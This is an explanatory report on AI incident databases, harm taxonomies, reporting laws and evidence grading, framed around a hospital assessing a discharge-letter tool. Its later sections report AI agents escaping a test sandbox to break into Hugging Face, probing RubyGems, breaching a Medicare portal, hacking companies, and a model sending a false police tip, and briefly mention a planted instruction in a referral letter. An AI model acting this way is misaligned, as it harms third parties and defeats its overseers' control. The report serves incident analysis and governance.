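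Intangible harm caused more disagreement among CSET's annotators. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET decided not to separate events from issues for intangible harm, because the news reports rarely contained enough detail.

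A team can also filter CSET's data by sector, the system's level of autonomy, the basis of any unequal treatment, and whether the incident happened during a test. The hospital's tool would have autonomy level 3, meaning it makes suggestions and a human decides whether to follow them. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 15 incidents in health and social work, seven of which meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

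The main drawback is that CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Filtering by its health sector therefore misses the later cases involving medical scribes, which are among the closest to the hospital's tool.

CSET's first edition, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, had a field for the overall severity of harm, but Hoffmann and Frase left it out of the 2023 framework and deferred it to future work. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a project that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database, has since built a severity scale on CSET's categories. The scale originally covered ten types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker rates each incident separately for each type, on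 five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

Two features of the scale can mislead a team. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the rating may mean that the harm was tiny or that the journalist never mentioned it. The scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many. If thousands of discharge letters each left out a minor detail, every letter might be rated negligible even though family doctors were gradually losing track of their patients' care.

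### Known and suspected causes

Unlike MIT's and CSET's labels, those of the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) are meant to explain what went wrong inside a system. They cover what the system was for, how its developers built it, and the technical reasons for the failure. Because outsiders rarely know the exact causes, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor) has annotators mark each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. Annotators also attach the supporting passage from the report and a comment explaining their reasoning.

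Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method on Incident 72. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator first identifies the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the news report. The annotator then looks up earlier translation incidents, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". Using these cases and expert knowledge of translation software, the annotator chooses likely methods, including a neural network, and then likely failures, including limited training data and distributional bias (a skew in the training data).

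The evidence gets weaker at each step. In a comment on Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database, an annotator presumes that Facebook's software had learned from too few examples of a man's Arabic dialect. That is a reasonable guess, but only Facebook could have checked it. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered roughly 12% of the database, known and potential labels were about equally common.

A confirmed cause is much more useful to an assurance team than a guess. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* concerns an algorithm from the health company Optum that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* found that this happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Because access to care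 is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A team that only suspected skewed data might have collected more records, which would not have helped while the algorithm still predicted cost.

The same incident shows that causal labels can be debatable. MIT's software coded the cause as "AI", but MIT's definition of a human cause includes people's choice of poor training data, and choosing cost as a stand-in for illness is a very similar decision.

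GMF is of limited use for finding incidents like the hospital's. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24). Chatbots have 18. The hospital may get more from the method than from the existing labels, because the team can mark causes as known or potential in its own notes on any entry, separating those that suggest a fix from those it could test.

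### One incident under every taxonomy

The table codes Incident 827, the Whisper case, in full because medical transcription is close to the hospital's use. The MIT cause and domain labels come from the database. The other labels are illustrative and apply the published definitions to the reported facts. The table also includes the risk levels of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, because MIT's tracker applies them too.

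| Taxonomy | Code | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Straightforward |
| MIT domain | False or misleading information, or lack of capability or robustness | The label differs between two copies of the entry |
| CSET harm | Tangible harm: issue. Intangible harm: detrimental content | The description identifies no injured patient, but mentions invented racial commentary and violent language |
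| MIT severity | Physical harm: negligible | "Negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that type |
| EU AI Act | High risk or lower | The answer may depend on whether the particular product is a medical device |
| GMF | Goal: transcription (known). Failure: generating misinformation (known); failure to generalise to unusual speech (potential) | The reports describe the invented text in detail but do not establish its cause |

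The two copies of the entry differ most clearly in their domain label. The current copy has the label "false or misleading information", while an older copy in the AI Incident Database has "lack of capability or robustness". The English description is identical in both. A hospital that filtered for false information would have found the incident only in the current copy.

Incident 732 concerns the same software and kind of failure but has a third label, "unequal performance across groups", because researchers at Cornell University found that Whisper was especially likely to invent text when speakers paused for a long time, as people with speech impairments may do. All three labels are defensible, but the hospital will miss evidence about this failure mode unless it searches all three subdomains.

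The taxonomies also differ on whether anyone was harmed. The entry lists patients as allegedly harmed. Under CSET's definitions, the physical harm is only potential, and on MIT's severity scale it would be negligible. If the hospital sorted incidents by severity of physical harm, this one would rank near the bottom, despite strong evidence that the failure is real. Fortune reports that one engineer found invented text in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and that computer scientists found 187 cases in more than 13,000 clear audio clips.

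Annotators occasionally disagree about whether AI was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 205* describes a disinformation campaign that used AI-generated profile pictures, but CSET's annotator wrote that "no AI was involved" and that hackers had gained access to accounts through phishing. The entry covers four reports, and the annotator seems to have been describing a different part of the story.

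### Cases that editors find hard to classify

Some disagreements come from the events themselves. Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring problems from their years of editing the AI Incident Database.

Many incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since some children went into foster care. Editors could have recorded a separate incident for each family, but the database has a single entry for the whole scandal, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of victims. If the hospital's tool listed stopped drugs in 80 letters, those errors could also become one entry.

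A related difficulty is that the same model of car may crash many times for similar reasons, and investigators often group the crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart. The problem is worse for chatbots with millions of users, because even a rare error will affect thousands of people. The editors proposed treating these repeated failures as "variants".

Harm to society may have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. No single viewer clearly suffered, but the effect on political debate could be serious. The editors include such cases but concede that these are among the hardest to analyse and compare.

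Finally, some facts are impossible to recover. A company may not have kept its logs, or users may have changed the system's settings. Even with complete logs, nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. If a patient at the hospital bled after taking a drug that the tool had wrongly listed, doctors might never know whether the patient would have bled anyway. Paeth and colleagues conclude that compulsory reporting would not remove this uncertainty, and that databases should record it openly, as GMF does.

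CSET repeatedly refined its definitions and examples, which reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires new taxonomies to have definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and favours organisations that will keep applying them to new incidents. CSET's taxonomy is still on the site, but it would be at a disadvantage under this policy.

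### The June 2026 reliability pilot

Language models have done most of the labelling since CSET stopped, so anyone who filters by label depends on their reliability. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with human experts.

The researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports independently and classified every incident for severity, EU AI Act risk level, cause, domain and subdomain. They followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside information. The researchers measured how well the two reviewers agreed. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The researchers scored the models against these labels.

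For cause, domain and subdomain, the researchers counted exact matches. For severity and EU risk level, where the categories have an order, they also used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A difference of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4, and three levels as 9. Adding these up over all the ratings gives the observed disagreement, and kappa compares it with the amount expected by chance:

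kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which means they disagreed only 31% less than they would by chance, and 0.56 on EU risk level. By a common convention, 0.31 is "fair" agreement and 0.56 is "moderate".

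The reviewers may have agreed on most severity ratings even though kappa for those ratings was low. Most incidents involve only a few of the pilot's ten types of harm, so most ratings were probably "negligible". When nearly all ratings are the same, reviewers would rarely disagree even by chance, so a few differences can lower kappa sharply.

| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | Models' results with the original instructions |
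|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten types of harm for each incident) | Several models matched or beat the agreement between the humans |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of the eight models scored below chance |
| Cause | 30 (three parts for each incident) | Every model comfortably beat the human level |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to the human level |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some models fell short by about one incident |

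Four models scored below chance on EU risk level: Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Across all the models and instructions tested, 57% of the errors put the risk too low and 43% put it too high. MIT suggests that the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart.

The researchers then asked one of the models, Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially those that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

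This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to show how accurate a model is. If a model matches the consensus on eight out of ten, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Kappa is even more fragile. Suppose two reviewers each place five incidents at level 2 and five at level 3 of a four-level scale, agree on eight, and differ by one level on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2 and the disagreement expected by chance is 5, so kappa is 0.60. If one reviewer then moves a single incident from an agreed level 2 to level 4, the observed disagreement rises to 6 and the expected disagreement to 7, and kappa drops from 0.60, which is moderate agreement, to 0.14, which is almost none. MIT's researchers acknowledge the problem and treat differences of one or two incidents as noise.

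Some of the gain from the revised instructions may be specific to the ten incidents used to measure it. The clarifications came from studying mistakes on those same incidents, and the researchers kept the best of six versions. Only a test on new incidents can show how much of the gain carries over, and MIT plans to set some aside for this.

The comparison with humans also favours the models, because the researchers compared each human with the other human but compared the models with a consensus the two humans reached after discussion. Suppose each human is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. They will then agree on only 64% of incidents. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match a correct consensus on 80% of incidents, so it will seem more accurate than the humans even though it is not.

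The pilot is better evidence about large effects. Half the models scored below chance on EU risk labels with the original instructions, which is a good reason to distrust labels produced that way. The causal labels seem more reliable, since all eight models did well on them. The other labels remain largely untested, because ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains and the pilot included none of the three newer types of harm. The pilot also couldn't show whether the news reports were true, since the humans and the models all worked from the same text.

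MIT intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions, so labels may change between searches. The hospital should save the labels it relied on, with the date, in its assurance plan. For the few dozen entries that could affect its decisions, two team members should read the original reports and code them separately, then compare their results. Where they disagree, the plan should record both answers and the fact that would settle the question, such as whether the wrong text ever reached a patient's record.

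## Where entries come from and how far to trust them

An accurately labelled entry can still mislead if the story behind it is false, and labels can't reveal failures that nobody reported. The hospital's team therefore has to know how an entry reached the catalogue. Entries come from published lists of risks, the press, outside researchers, companies' own disclosures and reports required by law.

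### Risks copied from published frameworks

MIT's repository takes its entries from documents instead of events. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases for work that classifies AI risks, screened the results, followed citations and asked experts what the search had missed. They copied the risks from each qualifying document and coded them by cause and domain. Readers can propose more documents through a public form, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative considers them for later versions.

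The screening confirms only that a document sets out a structured list of AI risks, not that any of those risks are real. A risk gets the same kind of row whether its source offers measurements or only an argument that the risk could occur. The nine documents that MIT added in December 2025 include government reports, journal articles and preprints (papers released before peer review).

This route is also slow. One of the nine is a UK government paper from 2023, and four more date from 2024, so the team should not expect to learn about new failures from the repository. The row leaves out the source's reasoning, so the team should take ten minutes to read the cited page before spending a week testing for one of these risks.

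### Events taken from the news

The AI Incident Database takes most of its material from the press. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports after eight years and describes each one as a debate. McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database.

The editors decide whether a story describes an AI incident, whether the incident is new, and how to summarise it. They can compare accounts, but they normally cannot inspect the system or read the company's logs, so the entries refer to "alleged" developers and "allegedly" harmed parties. An editor's approval means that a story belongs in the database but does not establish that the story is correct.

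A team can also trust an entry too much because it has several reports. The average incident has more than three, but these may be newspapers repeating one news agency's story, in which case the team has only one source.

The OECD's automated monitor covers far more news than a few editors could read, but it lacks a human editor who might notice that a story is only a prediction or describes an old event. A failure that never reaches the news cannot enter the monitor. It can enter the AI Incident Database, but only if someone who knows about it submits a report.

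### Flaws that outside researchers find

A flaw report describes a weakness somebody has found in a system, whether or not it has harmed anyone. A good one lists the system and version, the conditions and steps that produce the failure, who it could harm, and whether the supplier knows. Others can then repeat the test, which is a stronger check than an editor's reading of a news story. The hospital could run the same steps on its own tool.

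Few AI flaw reports follow a standard form. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for both reporting AI incidents and analysing them afterwards. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is one attempt at a reporting standard. It lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI model, and makes seven of them mandatory. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework. A common form makes reports more complete and easier to compare, but a company that completes every field can still be wrong about the cause of an incident.

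Outsiders also see only part of an incident. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's AI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The agents' purpose is still in dispute, and most of the evidence that could settle it is probably in OpenAI's logs.

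### What companies choose to disclose

A developer usually has the best evidence about a failure and also decides how much of that evidence to release. In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI disclosed in July that models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability had left the closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

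OpenAI published a technical report and gave access to investigators from two outside AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Few other incidents have had as much outside scrutiny. However, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

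Companies also choose when to disclose incidents, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two delays. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

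A third delay, unlike the first two, came from late detection. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not detect the message until late September and told the police in early October. A promise of openness would not have helped much, because a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. The hospital's supplier has the same problem if nobody there is looking at the drafts.

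It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has had none. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described OpenAI's formal plans for responding to incidents, but found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious ones. When KQED covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a failure to contain a model. KQED warned that the others might have had similar events, and cases at Google and Meta have since become public.

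### How the record tilts

These routes favour some failures over others, as MIT's AI Incident Tracker shows. According to charts on the MIT AI Risk Repository site, the tracker codes about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as having happened before deployment. Malicious use is the domain with the most incidents, and the vast majority of those concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The site's yearly figures show that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents.

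MIT cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. The figures cover only what people report, so they don't show that half of all harm from AI is deliberate or that 98% of failures occur after launch. Developers normally fix faults they find in testing without telling a journalist, so these faults rarely reach the database.

The trend over time needs the same caution. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents that the tracker attributes to lack of capability or robustness fell. That category includes many of the errors that the hospital fears, but the fall doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable. Suppose there were 50 such incidents in a year with 100 reports, and 50 again in a year with 250. The share would drop from 50% to 20% although nothing had improved. (These numbers are illustrative.)

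A fake video of a politician is public from the start, so journalists can watch it, and its victim is recognisable. A wrong discharge letter is harder to catalogue because it is a private document about one patient and looks just like a correct one. Before it can become an entry, somebody has to notice the error, trace it to the software and tell someone outside the hospital. Usually a journalist also has to think it worth a story.

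Even if each step is fairly likely, few cases get through all of them. Take the hospital that has no pharmacist checking the drafts, where up to 80 letters a year wrongly list a stopped drug. Suppose family doctors notice a quarter of the errors, which makes 20. Somebody traces a quarter of those to the tool instead of blaming a tired colleague, which leaves five. One in ten of the traced cases becomes known outside the health service, and the press covers one in ten of those. The public record would then gain one story every 20 years. (All figures are illustrative.)

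The best evidence about medical transcription became public because people looked for errors, including Ontario's auditor general and the researchers who tested Whisper. If the team finds no entry about discharge summaries, it has learned very little about whether tools that write them fail, and the number of entries it does find is not a failure rate.

### The reporting rules in late 2026

Compulsory reporting could correct some of this bias, because it does not depend on what interests journalists. But the rules in force in December 2026 cover few systems and mostly apply only after severe harm.

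| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incident | Promptly | Originally due to apply from August 2026; providers should check for a postponement |
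| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Enacted, but not in effect until the beginning of 2027 |
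| US federal guidance | Nobody has a clear legal duty | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | Voluntary; published in October 2026 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. According to DLA Piper (2025), the AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised.

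California's definition is narrower. KQED says it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and Mission Local says it also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer that breaks the law faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature also required a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law.

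New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report a model that breaks out.

The federal government has a broad, voluntary definition of an AI control incident. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the national standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even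 if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The guidance asks developers to notify the government and to share information publicly. It does not count following an attacker's instructions as uninstructed action, so a planted line in a referral letter that changed the hospital's medicine list would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

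Of these rules, only Article 73 is likely to apply directly to the hospital's tool, and only if the tool counts as high-risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the duty to report falls on the provider, so the hospital would need to tell its supplier what had happened. If a patient bled again because of a wrong letter, that could count as serious harm to health, but the same mistake would not be reportable under the EU's definition if the pharmacist caught it.

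### What the thresholds left out

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under these rules. The law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and no one had died or been injured.

The state has a reasonable argument for a high threshold. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and trivial reports could easily overwhelm a small office. But Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way for the state to learn about AI risks before it writes stricter rules, and say that California must make sure it receives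 enough information about serious incidents. The law cannot serve that purpose if the state receives no reports in a year of widely publicised failures.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office about the Hugging Face event, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the event arguably caused none of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident, and that the Commission's statement that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover testing at all, because of its exemption for research.

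When reporting thresholds are unclear, the company that would have to report an incident is the first to decide whether it qualifies. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September 2026 that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems episode. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. The essay *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* identifies the same weakness in both the European and Californian rules, under which authorities may systematically miss incidents because developers decide what to escalate.

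A report may not give the authority enough information. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents about their models' break-ins, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

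*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy think tank GovAI, proposes to close the gap by making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. The EU currently requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. More reports would mean more work for the authorities, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels could work together. For example, a company might have to report a death but be free to report a near miss without penalty.

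Lower thresholds would still leave out many failures like the hospital's, because most of the new duties fall on the developers of the largest models. Matias and Zhang point out that developers often cannot see what goes wrong after they release a model for others to download and run. If the hospital's supplier had built its tool on such a model, the model's developer might never hear about the stopped anticoagulant. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

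### Confidential sharing or public records

The people who know most about a failure often have good reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. McGregor sees the same conflict in accident data, which companies need to improve their products but which can expose them to product liability claims. McGregor argues that security is commercially simpler because companies already work together to make their products more secure. This may partly explain why MITRE's sharing of attack techniques has moved faster than any comparable effort on ordinary malfunctions.

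Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. A full account of why a draft listed the wrong drug might reveal how the supplier selects records, instructs the model and filters its output. If the cause is a security weakness, publishing the details before a fix is ready could help attackers.

Supporters of confidential sharing often point to aviation. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that the industry systematically collects, investigates and shares reports, and lets people report without being identified. Turri expects that a similar channel for AI would encourage engineers and whistleblowers to describe failures in detail, since they would have less to fear.

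Confidential reports are much less useful to people outside the group that receives them. If an outside team is told only that "a summarising tool at a hospital listed a stopped drug", it learns what to test for but cannot check the account or tell whether its own supplier was involved. Confidentiality can also protect a company's reputation when there is no secret to keep. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems episode.

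People can use public records in ways the original reporters never planned. MIT's tracker, CSET's harm labels and the taxonomy of responses by Popchanovska and colleagues all depend on public incident data. Publishing an entry also lets the people involved dispute it and lets a buyer ask a supplier about a particular failure.

The main objection to publicity is that it can penalise companies for being candid. A company that discloses ten incidents may look more dangerous than a rival that has found just as many and disclosed none. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

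Sources also disagree about how quickly companies should report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and says companies may share less if sharing can accidentally trigger a duty to report. Both concerns are plausible, but the Australian case shows the drawback of waiting. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. An early notice followed by a full report would address most of the concern about analysis.

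Some existing rules are meant to make reporting safer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the same principle in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and notes that the code also has developers consider near misses when they reassess risks. This principle does not stop a court from considering the facts in a report. GovAI goes further and suggests trials of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

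The case for keeping the details of a failure confidential is stronger than the case for concealing that it happened. It would be sensible to give investigators the full account and publish a short notice with the product, the version, the failure and the remedy. That would meet most of the hospital's needs without exposing the supplier's designs. The supplier would still fear being sued, so some reports would be late or vague.

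### Grading the evidence in an entry

One entry can contain both strong and weak claims, so the team should grade each claim it intends to use. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who observed the failure? Someone who had the logs, the letters or the patient's record is a better source than someone repeating an account.
2. Who checked the claim, and could that check have shown it to be false?
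3. How many separate origins does the claim have? Ten newspapers that quote one agency count as one.
4. Does the entry name the product, the version and the setting?
5. Who decided what to leave out, and what did they stand to lose?
6. Did anyone establish the cause and the harm, or only infer them?

The team can rate a claim as strong if it rests on direct evidence that somebody independent has examined or reproduced, moderate if the evidence is direct but nobody independent has confirmed it, and weak if it is second-hand or a guess. A predicted risk with no reported case needs a separate label so that nobody mistakes it for an event.

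| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Accounts from both companies and an outside investigation | Strong |
| OpenAI handled the break-in well | Only the company could judge; the investigators agreed not to examine this | Weak |
| OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw at RubyGems | Outside researchers' evidence, which OpenAI could not confirm | Moderate |
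| Whisper invents passages in transcripts | Engineers and several groups of researchers found cases | Strong |
| Whisper's inventions have injured patients | Incident 827 identifies no injured patient | Weak |
| A risk in MIT's repository that has no reported case | The judgement of the source's authors | Foreseen only |

The assurance plan should record the grade and the reason for it next to the claim. A claim with weak evidence can still be worth checking if the check is quick. If comparing 20 drafts with their drug charts takes an afternoon, the team doesn't need to wait for better evidence from another hospital.

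## Finding the entries that apply to a given system

The hospital's team needs a search that narrows thousands of entries to a few dozen worth reading closely. Searching for the name of the product or its supplier works badly, though it is the obvious choice.

### Why names are poor search terms

Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) say in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that the name of the tool or vendor is the least reliable way to link incidents to a system. Incidents involving a widely used model come from many unrelated uses, and an incident involving a different model may carry the same risk.

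Suppose the hospital's supplier built its tool on an OpenAI model. Some of the AI Incident Database's entries for OpenAI and its models don't help a team checking discharge letters. The first entry on the database's *OpenAI* page, Incident 1487, is an allegation that ChatGPT helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The entries for OpenAI's models include a Munich court's ruling that ChatGPT reproduced protected song lyrics.

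The entries that a name search misses are a bigger problem. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. An entry may also name a different company from the one the team searches for. Fortune reported in 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. But the AI Incident Database's *Patients reliant on Whisper* page (Incident 827) lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer and doesn't list Nabla. A hospital that searched for its supplier, Nabla, would miss the entry.

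Searching the full text of the news reports helps a little. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that several reports on one incident contain more of the words a user might search for, but Incident 827 has only one report. A search can also return irrelevant incidents because words have more than one use. Searching for "discharge" could return Incident 608, in which a lawsuit alleges that an insurer's faulty algorithm led to patients' premature discharge from care facilities. That algorithm decided on insurance cover and had nothing to do with letters.

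Kornilova and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how people write incident reports and organisations' own records. Incident reports describe a failure but include little about the system's purpose. An organisation's records include the purpose, but mix it with details of data handling, controls and review status.

### Filtering by taxonomy

The team can instead filter entries by the labels that editors or software have given them. This became practical for the whole AI Incident Database when *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that had used a language model to classify all the database's reports under MIT's taxonomies. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues had counted only 214 incidents with CSET's harm labels.

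The hospital first translates its concerns into labels. It looks for unintentional AI failures in four subdomains: false information, lack of robustness, unequal performance and overreliance. It looks for deliberate attacks separately, in the security subdomain. Finally, someone reads the descriptions and discards the entries that don't apply.

A filter works even when nobody knows who developed the system, but most labels describe the harm and its cause, while the hospital also cares about the job the system was doing. For example, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1281*, a kidney-transplant patient in Hyderabad reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicines on a chatbot's suggestion and suffered graft failure. A filter for false information would probably return this entry. It involves the wrong medicines, as the hospital fears, but the patient reportedly followed a chatbot's advice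 instead of a clinician's, whereas the hospital's tool writes drafts that clinicians check.

MIT's tracker reduces this problem because it can also filter by a system's main purpose, such as making deepfake videos (the most common). But categories differ between databases, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) confirms, so the team still needs a new filter for each one.

A team can also filter by who was affected. The AI Incident Database's *Patients* page includes a data exposure affecting 483,000 patients, a collection of surgical robot malfunctions, and a Michigan drugmaker that used AI agents to draft manufacturing records without adequate quality review. The drugmaker's case is useful because the hospital also plans to have software draft official records for people to check, but a team that filtered only for medical software might miss it.

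### Matching on intended use

Trustible, a company that sells an AI governance platform, compares systems by what they are for. Kornilova, its director of machine learning, and colleagues describe a method with four steps:

1. A language model reads each incident and writes a plausible statement of the system's purpose, as somebody might have written it before deployment.
2. A language model reduces the organisation's description of its own system to the same kind of statement.
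3. Another model turns each statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Software compares the vectors, so that the incidents whose purposes are most similar to the system's come first.

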